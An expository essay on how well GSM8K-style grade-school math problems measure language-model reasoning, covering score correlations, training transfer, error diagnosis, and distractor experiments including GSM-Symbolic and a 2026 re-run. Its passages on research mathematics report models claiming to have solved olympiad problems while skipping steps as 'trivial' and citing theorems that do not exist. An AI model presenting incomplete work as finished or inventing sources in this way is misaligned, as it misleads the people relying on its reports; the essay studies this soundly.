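To test whether GSM8K scores predict other scores, researchers collect results for many models on many tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate. They then use factor analysis, or the related principal component analysis, to find a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations. Psychologists developed these methods to study general intelligence in people.

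Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied them to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. GSM8K scores correlated at 0.96 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Nineteen models had results on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond. One component accounted for 90 percent of the variation in those scores, and GSM8K contributed to it about as much as each of the other four tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten standard tests, attributes 75 percent of the variation to one factor.

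A model's GSM8K score has been a good guide to its scores on other tests. Model size may explain this, as age did in the primary school example. Larger models trained on more text are better at almost everything, whether or not the tasks share a skill. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the average of 0.82 that Krakauer found across eight tests.

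That match is a coincidence of round numbers, but there is direct evidence that model size matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, in which the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on new tests better than an earlier method that also used scaling laws. Kearns used the separate tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, so the analysis doesn't show what would remain of GSM8K's correlations once size is accounted for. Krakauer adds two more shared causes: newer models are better than older ones, and companies train their models on much the same text.

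Krakauer's second component, which covers about 7 percent of the variation, has GSM8K and HumanEval at one end and the harder MATH and GPQA at the other. Krakauer reads this as a contrast between execution and reasoning. It could also be a ceiling effect, because GSM8K scores had little room left to rise while scores on MATH and GPQA were still climbing. A ceiling effect could also explain Krakauer's finding that the main component's share of the variation fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after September 2024, since a test on which every model scores near the maximum can't correlate strongly with other tests. The 64 percent figure is also based on only four models.

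A stricter check is to compare models with similar GSM8K scores. Hosseini and colleagues did this in effect, and found that such models could differ widely on pairs of GSM8K problems solved in a row. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, had nearly the same GSM8K score, but one fell 21.9 points short of its expected score on the pairs and the other only 2.6. Since a high GSM8K score doesn't reliably predict performance on two GSM8K problems in a row, it is weak evidence of performance on less similar tasks.

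### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

Training experiments can avoid the problem of common causes because researchers change one thing about a model and see what else changes. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, tested whether arithmetic practice helps with grade-school word problems. They trained small models on about 1.3 million computer-generated calculations before training them on GSM8K. In one test problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than that. Without the extra practice, FlanT5-Large set the problem up correctly but added 38 and 6 to get 42. After the practice, it correctly calculated 44 fish sausages and a total of 82.

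Practising arithmetic first raised FlanT5-Large's GSM8K score from 22.4 to 27.7 percent when the model then trained on about 175,000 worked solutions. GPT2-Large, a weak older model, fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent when Gangwar and colleagues followed the arithmetic with only the 6,961 original solutions, but rose from 19.9 to 24.3 percent with the larger set. They think the arithmetic had specialised the model so much that it needed more examples to adapt. These results fit the earlier evidence that small models lose many marks to calculation errors. But they concern transfer from arithmetic to word problems, and the case for grade-school tests needs evidence of transfer from word problems to something else.

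Motwani and colleagues provide that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. One version practised on ordinary GSM8K problems. Another worked its way up from single problems to chains of five. Neither saw any harder mathematics in this training. These are their scores, in percent, on a set of MATH problems, on AIME (a difficult US high-school competition) and on two tasks outside mathematics:

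| Practice | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Propositional logic | Putting sentences in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 5.1 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| Single GSM8K problems | 66.2 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| Chains of GSM8K problems | 69.2 | 10.5 | 47.1 | 18.8 |

Easy problems can evidently teach a model skills that carry over to other tasks, but most of the benefit came from chaining the problems together. Practice on single problems barely helped with chains of two and nearly halved the logic score. Even with chained practice, geometry scores fell from 3.7 to 2.6 percent.

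Training a model too long on single problems can lower its scores on longer ones. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its scores on both single problems and pairs of problems rose for the first 100 training steps. By 400 steps, its score on single problems was still rising, but its score on pairs had dropped.

Hase and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2024 paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They fine-tuned models on easy problems and tested them on harder ones, using GSM8K among other datasets. Opedal and colleagues caution that the models may already have seen the datasets, and that the paper's measures of difficulty depend mainly on a problem's length, which is a poor guide to how its steps fit together.

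Whether mathematical training improves a model more generally seems to depend on the method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models and then ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B. They took one set of mathematics problems and used it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and only the final answers counted. These are average scores, in percent, on three groups of four tests:

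| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Conversation, instructions and everyday facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and training the model to copy solutions both improved mathematics and other reasoning, but the model lost more than half of its score on the third group when it was trained to copy. (The paper gives the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four individual scores average 51.0.) Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than copying did, which may be why it left other abilities intact.

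Some of the apparent gains in reasoning probably don't reflect better reasoning. On one planning test, the model scored 10.7 percent before training and between 65 and 70 percent after training, whichever kind was used. The raw model had not been trained to answer questions, so it may have learned mostly how to present an answer. The training problems, which included problems from MATH, were also well above grade-school level.

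*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on long written solutions was the only method that consistently improved other kinds of reasoning, while short solutions and further general training on mathematical text did little. This is compatible with the results of Huan and colleagues, who also saw other reasoning improve after supervised fine-tuning and found the damage in tasks that need little reasoning. The work of Motwani and colleagues likewise suggests that practice in working through many dependent steps carries over to other tasks, and single grade-school problems provide little of that practice.

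### Good at hard mathematics, bad at easy questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scores above 80 percent on the competition problems in MATH, but Hosseini and colleagues found that it solved fewer than 60 percent of their pairs of grade-school problems. This result is hard to square with the view that grade-school problems measure the foundation of mathematical reasoning, since a model that solves hard problems should then rarely fail easy ones. The model apparently specialised in solving problems given one at a time.

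Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, because that would require two of the starting numbers to differ by a multiple of 3. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered the easy version correctly, but it used an elaborate argument about remainders instead of pairing off the chameleons.

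| | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

Models fail on these trivial puzzles partly because they have memorized the originals, as they had with the altered puzzles in RoR-Bench. When Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the trivial puzzles a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans, every model improved. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55 to 66. On the same 64 puzzles, o3 did no worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. These failures are therefore better evidence of whether a model identifies when easy reasoning is enough than of whether it can do that reasoning.

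Other examples are out of date. Most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested got 20-digit additions wrong, for instance, but newer models with reasoning switched on get them right.

The opposite case, a model that does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, is much more common. Before its extra training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 83 percent of GSM8K and 5 percent of AIME. A gap is expected because AIME requires techniques that grade-school problems don't, and a model can reason well without knowing them. But missing techniques can't fully explain the low AIME score, because training only on chained grade-school problems doubled it. The model must already have known the mathematics needed for some of the competition problems.

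## Why short failures are easy to diagnose

The fifth premise is that failures on grade-school problems are short enough for a person to find the step that went wrong. One of the problems that Cobbe and colleagues printed alongside their models' solutions shows how much work this takes. Cindy's math and science books weigh 2 pounds each, her French book weighs 4 and her English book 3, and her history book weighs twice as much as her English book. The total is 2 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 17 pounds. A fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answered 25:

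1. The math and science books weigh 2 × 2 = 4 pounds.
2. The French and English books weigh 4 + 3 = 7.
3. The history book weighs 7 × 2 = 14.
4. All the books weigh 4 + 7 + 14 = 25.

The first error is in step 3. The history book weighs twice as much as the English book alone, but the model doubled the combined weight of the English and French books. Step 4 adds correctly but includes the resulting 14. A reader can confirm that this misread quantity is the only mistake by changing step 3 to 3 × 2 = 6 and redoing the last sum, which gives 4 + 7 + 6 = 17.

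Cobbe and colleagues printed two more wrong solutions to this problem, each of which a checking model had ranked highest among many attempts. One was missing the step for the math and science books and reached 13. The other counted only one of the two 2-pound books and reached 15.

Calculation errors are just as easy to spot. In another problem, Jeff and Brad split $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The large model correctly wrote 5x = 100 for Brad's share x, but concluded that x = 25 and gave Jeff the whole $100. It had a calculator, but it entered 25 instead of 100 ÷ 5.

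### Finding an error is easier than naming it

In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and sorted them by the changes needed to correct the written steps. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the text, 18 to a single missing step and 7 to other causes, such as invented facts and repetitive output. The 540-billion-parameter version solved many of the problems in all three groups.

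The error analysis had no separate category for arithmetic. Adding a calculator raised the larger model's GSM8K score only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent, so few of its failures were purely calculation errors.

Some errors clearly fit one category, while others could fit several. Stephen's groceries cost $40, plus a 25 percent fee, $3 for delivery and a $4 tip. The smaller PaLM left out the tip and answered $53 instead of $57, which is a missing step. When Tracy cut a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, the model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24 pieces instead of 8. Wei and colleagues called this a misunderstanding, but it could equally count as a missing step, since the model never converted feet to inches, or as a wrong operation, since it multiplied where it should have divided. Readers who agree that the line is wrong could easily classify it differently, so counts of error types are only rough.

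In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) avoided this difficulty by asking raters only to find the first step with a major mistake. The raters saw a GSM8K problem, the official solution and a model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if a solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The raters produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

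Grade-school solutions are easier to check than other mathematics, but checking them still takes care. Two raters marked a fifth of the solutions so that the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers discarded about 20 percent of the data because it came from raters who often disagreed with others or from problems that raters found ambiguous. They used only one dataset because recruiting people who could judge the steps accurately was expensive.

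### The Alice problem

Short problems are also easy to vary, which helps narrow down what a model gets wrong. In a well-known example, a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice and her M sisters.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave conventional language models four versions of the puzzle, at least 30 times per version and prompt. When the models could write out their steps, GPT-4o averaged 59 percent, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent. All the others scored below 40 percent, and many never got it right. Llama 3 70B, which scored 93 percent on GSM8K, averaged 5 percent on the puzzle, although that average includes runs in which it was told not to write out its steps.

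The usual wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out. To find out why, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | Skill it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | The original puzzle |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding brothers and sisters |
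| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that sisters share brothers |

Models that almost always failed the original did well on the other three questions. The question about the number of girls is especially informative because it used the same numbers as the original and had the same answers. The models could count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters, so they had trouble recognising that she is one of her brother's sisters. Anyone can write such a minimal pair in a minute and work out both answers in their head.

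Scores also varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models failed to recognise the same structure in different versions. But these two versions differ in order as well as numbers, since one mentions the brothers first and the other the sisters. Asking about "1 brother and 4 sisters" could separate the effect of the order from that of the numbers.

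Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved nearly every version of the original. It did badly on a similar puzzle in which Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (7). Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude's training data had included the original puzzle. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original, it showed the same pattern.

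They tested reasoning models on a version about friends, with an added sentence to rule out other readings. If Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, and all of them are friends with each other and nobody else, how many female friends does one of the men have? The answer is again 7. On six versions of this problem, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent and o1-mini 53 percent, though both scored at least 90 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored much higher, and its scores varied less.

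The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its scores don't describe current ones. The best models of late 2026 answered nearly all the everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which suggests that they would solve most puzzles like this. Because the original puzzle has been public for more than two years, a correct answer to it would still be weak evidence, and a tester should write a new version.

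Song, Han and Goodman note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) that research on reasoning failures usually begins with simple, intuitive tests and then moves to larger evaluations. The Alice problem is a good example of these simple tests. It isolates one failure very well, but a handful of similar puzzles can't show how often models make that mistake on other kinds of problems. Nezhurina and colleagues list this lack of variety as a key limitation.

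### Harder mathematics needs a better reader

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, 2025) tested eight models on 50 word problems that require only high-school mathematics. Boye, an experienced teacher, marked all 400 solutions by hand. Because he was the only marker, the study couldn't measure agreement between markers, but it does show how marking gets harder.

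In one problem, the solver has to decide whether it is possible to number the edges of a cube from 1 to 12 so that the four edges of every face have the same total. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six totals must add up to 2 × 78 = 156, which makes each one 26. Seven of the eight models got this far. But the calculation shows only what the total would be if such a numbering existed. A full solution also has to provide a numbering, which only o3-mini did.

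Several models treated the calculation as proof that the numbering was possible. All the arithmetic in such a solution can be correct, so the reader has to recognize that something is missing. DeepSeek-R1's mistake was easier to catch because it gave a numbering that didn't work, which anyone can check by adding up the faces.

The solution to an olympiad problem is a proof, and a confident phrase can hide a gap in it. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on the 2025 US Math Olympiad and found that they almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". The models' algebra and arithmetic were generally strong, so checking the calculations would have revealed little.

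Research mathematics is harder still to check. The First Proof benchmark consists of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished work. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced long, well-formatted proofs, most of them wrong. The mathematicians who had posed the questions wrote an analysis of each failure, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted these failures into four types:

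- The model cites a paper or a theorem that doesn't exist.
- It states a false or unproved claim as if it were background knowledge.
- It solves an easier problem and presents the result as an answer to the original.
- It gets each part of the argument right without checking that the parts fit together.

One question was whether a certain probability distribution from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. They are not equivalent. The model began by claiming that the distribution was equivalent to a simpler one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, but the model reasoned correctly from it to the wrong conclusion. Although the error comes early, only someone who knows the field can spot it.

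The fourth type of failure is even harder to locate, because every line may be correct. In a geometry question, the model's proof showed that a surface could be smoothed near each corner, but not that the smoothed pieces were compatible where they overlapped. Asking for the first wrong step would not have helped, because the error was a missing argument.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs by a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight failed, and a manual audit found at least one important unjustified claim in each. Their automatic tool, which searches for phrases such as "standard argument", caught the problem in only four. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common each type of failure is, but they show why a reader can't rely on surface clues.

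Models also sounded confident when they got the Alice problem wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues found elaborate justifications for wrong answers, including one from Command R+ that discussed whether the siblings might identify as non-binary. A reader can reject such an explanation by counting Alice's family, but has no comparable way to check the field-theory proof.

Formal languages such as Lean reduce this difficulty for hard mathematics by letting a computer check every step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because even in Lean a model can solve an easier problem than the one it was given.

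### Right answers from wrong steps

Faulty steps are harder to notice when the final answer is correct. In an example from Wei and colleagues, 36 penguins are sunbathing in the snow. One-third go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and then answered 12 without working that out. Its answer was correct only because the remaining third is the same size.

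Uesato and colleagues measured how often models reach correct answers through faulty steps. Two raters looked for major mistakes in the steps behind 200 correct answers from each of several models. The table compares three ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model. Its last column combines the two error rates to estimate how many problems the model solved with both a correct answer and sound steps.

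| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty step | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Imitated the official solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Imitated them, then trained with a checking model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |

The first two models got almost the same score on final answers, but the one trained on written solutions made far fewer mistakes in its steps. In the most extreme example, Tyrion uses two face masks on each of three daily outings, and the problem is to find how many he uses every two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

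The raters often disagreed, even though both had the official solution. For the model trained on final answers, at least one rater found a major mistake in 31.7 percent of the solutions, but both did in only 7.9 percent. This disagreement is the strongest evidence against the premise that anyone can diagnose a short solution. But the evidence covers only solutions with correct answers, where the mistakes are subtler and a reader can't confirm a mistake by checking whether fixing it also fixes the answer.

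The share of correct answers found to have faulty reasoning also depends on how strict the reader is. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from a model called LaMDA. Their appendix lists only the penguin solution as wrong, while the main text gives two. They accepted five others with minor flaws, such as "60 - 1/3 = 40" for taking a third away from 60, and a solution in which guests had eaten 14 pieces of pie when 14 were actually left over. Counting these five as wrong would raise the appendix's rate from 2 to 12 percent. Uesato and colleagues' raters found faulty steps in 11 to 20 percent of the correct answers from models that had no checking model. A stricter standard may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though the models also differed.

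In the high-school study, 21 of the 400 solutions had the right answer but faulty reasoning, which is 5 percent of all solutions but 10 percent of the 211 correct answers. All four correct answers from the weakest model, Mixtral, came from faulty reasoning. Some questions could be answered with "possible" or "impossible", which makes a lucky correct answer much more likely than on GSM8K, where the answer is a number.

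Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps also affect how researchers train checking models. Cobbe and colleagues labelled a solution as correct whenever its final answer was, so the training data included solutions with flawed reasoning labelled as correct, which they called false positives. Their checking model still learned something about the steps. In one case, it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. Under the final-answer rule, this score was an error, but Cobbe and colleagues thought it was right.

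Uesato and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. A checking model trained only on final answers agreed with human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the final answer internally. On easy problems, a model can help people check solutions, but people still have to determine how far to trust it.

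### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The first wrong step shows where the text goes wrong, but it may not be the cause of the wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the text may not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place in the network's activations.

There is good evidence that the steps weaker models write affect their answers. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA solved 14.3 percent of GSM8K problems when it gave the steps before the answer, 6.1 percent when it gave them after, and 6.5 percent when it left them out. If the steps only explained the answer to the reader, their position should have made little difference. The model's answer about Cindy's books suggests the same on a small scale, since its wrong weight for the history book reappears in the final sum.

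These results may not hold for stronger models. In Kurtulush's experiments, Qwen2.5 32B solved many GSM8K problems without writing any steps. A model that can solve a problem internally may compute the answer first and then write steps that lead to it. This is most likely on easy problems, where the model least needs written steps. Tyrion's masks may be an example. The numbers are right but the sentence about days makes no sense, so the numbers probably didn't come from that sentence.

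Newer models' work can also be harder to read, even when the problem is short. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 22,000 tokens to solve one of Boye and Moëll's puzzles, about arranging 37 dice to show as few dots as possible. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini didn't show users their full reasoning, so a reader could check only the solution presented at the end.

When the steps are visible, a researcher can test whether a model relies on them by changing a number in one line and letting the model continue. If the researcher changes the 14 pounds for Cindy's history book to 10 and the total drops from 25 to 21, the model used that line. If the total stays at 25, the model either ignored the line or had another way to get the answer, and finding that other way requires examining the model's internal computations.

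## When a wrong answer comes from a reasonable reading of the question

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The official answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The wrong step is easy to find, but it doesn't show why the model took it. The model may have imitated school problems in which a number near the end must be subtracted from the total. It may also have assumed, as people do in conversation, that nobody would mention five small kiwis unless they mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who published the problem in *GSM-Symbolic*, used such distractors (added statements that should not change the answer) to argue that language models don't genuinely reason. Researchers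 who reran the experiment in 2026 attributed the wrong answers to the questions instead.

### Shampoo, shoe sizes and bus rides

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, had already tested distractors on grade-school problems. They chose 100 problems from GSM8K and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each. They varied whether the sentence was on the story's topic, whether it mentioned a stranger or a relative or neighbour of the characters, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem or very different. These combinations gave 58,052 problems. The team used 4,000 of them and checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged.

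In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 each and last two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When a sentence was added about Maria's neighbour buying a new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months, OpenAI's Codex answered $96, as if Maria needed a new bar every month. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions first, it had Maria buying a bar every 10 months and answered $960.

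These are Codex's scores when it wrote out its steps:

| Added sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| All types | 72.4% |
| Off topic | 80.7% |
| On topic | 63.1% |
| All types, with permission to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% |
| All types, taking the most common of 20 answers | 88.1% |

A reasonable reading of the question can't explain the soap mistake, since a neighbour's shampoo has nothing to do with the price of soap. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the overall loss in accuracy. Taking the most common of 20 answers recovered far more. This suggests that the mistakes were inconsistent slips, because a model that had settled on a different reading would have given the same wrong answer most of the time.

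The 23-point drop is probably an overestimate, though. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and on a wider sample of GSM8K the same prompt solved only about 60 percent. Some of the 100 were therefore solved by luck, and almost any change to the text would have made the model fail a few of them. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length would have shown how many. But the selection can't explain why on-topic sentences lowered accuracy so much more than off-topic ones.

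### Small kiwis and last year's prices

Mirzadeh and colleagues made their distractors harder to dismiss. They added clauses that looked relevant to the templates they had already used to change names and numbers, and called the result GSM-NoOp because the clauses required no operation. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| | New names and numbers | With a distractor as well |
|---|---|---|
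| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The paper reports a drop of up to 65 percent, which matches the percentage-point difference between Phi-3-mini's score on the full GSM8K test (83.7) and its score here. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. They suggested that the models learned this from training problems in which every statement was relevant.

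The best evidence in GSM-Symbolic against a generous reading of these errors comes from a follow-up test. The prompt included eight worked solutions to other problems with distractors, and every solution correctly ignored the extra clause. A cooperative reader should have learned from them to ignore such clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Eight solutions to the same question with different numbers and no distractor didn't restore most models' scores either, although a few weaker models improved a lot. GSM-Symbolic names only those two small models in the first comparison, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4o or o1-preview.

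The paper prints two examples besides the kiwi problem. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90. That is a mistake on any sensible reading, because last year's prices don't affect what he pays now.

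In the other example, sourdough loaves cost $9 and muffins cost $3, and the question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered 7 × $9 − 8 × $3 = $39. The official answer is right if the question is taken literally, since giving a loaf away doesn't make it free. But the question is at least partly badly worded, because "if" normally introduces something that affects the answer, and a person at the cafe might well ask what the speaker meant.

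### The 2026 re-run

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers behind *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had to make their own:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 questions, with the three published examples as a guide. Of these, 945 were usable.
2. Opus and GPT-5.5 each labelled the distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
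3. For the main result, the researchers kept only the 117 that GPT-5.5 considered truly irrelevant.
4. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and the researchers compared their scores with and without distractors.

Scores fell almost as much on the unfiltered questions as in the original paper. On the 117 left after filtering, they fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the post, the models reasonably treated the extra information as possibly relevant, because there would be no other reason to mention that some of the apricots on a tree are unusually small.

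GPT-5.5 accepted one of these two clauses and rejected the other:

- "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls"
- "though last month they were on sale for €12 each"

GPT-5.5 accepted the siblings and rejected the price. The siblings are an easy case, because being somebody's brother doesn't change how many boys there are. The price is harder to call. According to the post, a solver who sees two prices might think either one is valid. But a question about what something costs today has a clear answer, and last month's price is no more relevant than last year's was in the problem about Liam. GPT-5.5 also accepted a statement that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, because the question was about a later period. By the same reasoning, the old price should be accepted too.

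Other rejections were clearly right. In one clause, officials reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and found them to be two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change his total. If so, the official answer is wrong, and a model that used the clause should have been marked correct. The large drop on the unfiltered questions is therefore weak evidence about Apple's questions. The post infers that the two sets of clauses were similar because the drops were similar in size, but faulty questions could have caused one drop and faulty reasoning the other.

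If a clause misleads a language model that is solving the problem, it may well mislead a language model that is auditing whether the clause matters. The audit would then remove the questions that models get wrong, even those that people would not find ambiguous, and the drop in accuracy would disappear whether or not ambiguity caused it. Even without this problem, a strict audit would probably keep the easiest clauses. People should have judged the clauses instead, which would have been quick at this level of mathematics.

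The auditors also disagreed. Opus accepted 36 percent of the clauses and GPT-5.5 accepted 12 percent. Their agreement was 0.32 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is less damaging than it looks, because most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. If kappa compares their decisions to keep or reject a clause, they agreed on about 73 percent of clauses, and Opus accepted roughly 100 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 accepted. Two auditors with such different acceptance rates can't reach a kappa much above 0.40.

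The small number of questions leaves a wide margin of error. If adding a clause changes whether the answer is right on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the change in score is about √(d/n). With d at 4 percent and n at 117, that is 1.8 points, so a measured drop of 2 points could reflect a real drop of more than 5, but not one anywhere near the 32 points that GPT-4o lost in the original experiment. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 clauses that Opus accepted.

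Neither side has proved its explanation. The re-run shows that GPT-4o, one of the models in the original paper, can ignore a clause that is plainly irrelevant. The 32-point drop must therefore depend heavily on the content of Apple's clauses, and without them nobody can tell how many were like Liam's prices and how many were like the sourdough. The claim that irrelevant information in general causes catastrophic failure was too broad for the strongest models of 2024, but Liam's bill shows that some of their mistakes were unreasonable.

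### Distractors without the ambiguity

A cleaner method is to build problems in which the extra text can't affect the correct answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs that specify how the quantities depend on each other, then added distractors at chosen points. The graph determines which quantities matter, so nobody has to judge. Irrelevant context still affected both the steps models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic.

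Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded a target problem with other complete problems. They repeated the target question at the end and instructed the model to answer only that, so the prompt gave no reason to use numbers from the other problems. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters performed fairly well with moderate numbers of extra word problems, but did worse when the extra problems shared the target's topic but used a different operation.

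Gupta and colleagues also gave the models a second task to do while they solved a word problem. Asking them to remember three words made no real difference (88.3 percent accuracy without the task and 88.5 with it), but asking them to count keywords lowered the average to 82.2. The worst result came from shuffling the sentences of the target and the other problems together, which added no text but lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 55.1 percent. Longer prompts are therefore not the main difficulty for these models, although people might also struggle with several stories mixed together.

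Tests in Bangla give similar results for some stronger models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when problems contained distractors. The most disruptive distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the main character. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four distractors to school problems. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 changed their reasoning to accommodate the distractors, often reaching wrong answers.

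On-topic distractors also lowered scores the most in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but this result has two possible explanations. The model may be matching patterns and confusing similar quantities, or it may be assuming, as a sensible reader would, that a fact about the person in the problem is more likely to matter than a fact about a stranger. Only experiments that rule out a relevant reading, such as those that add complete extra problems, show that distraction itself lowers scores.

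### The unwritten rules of school mathematics

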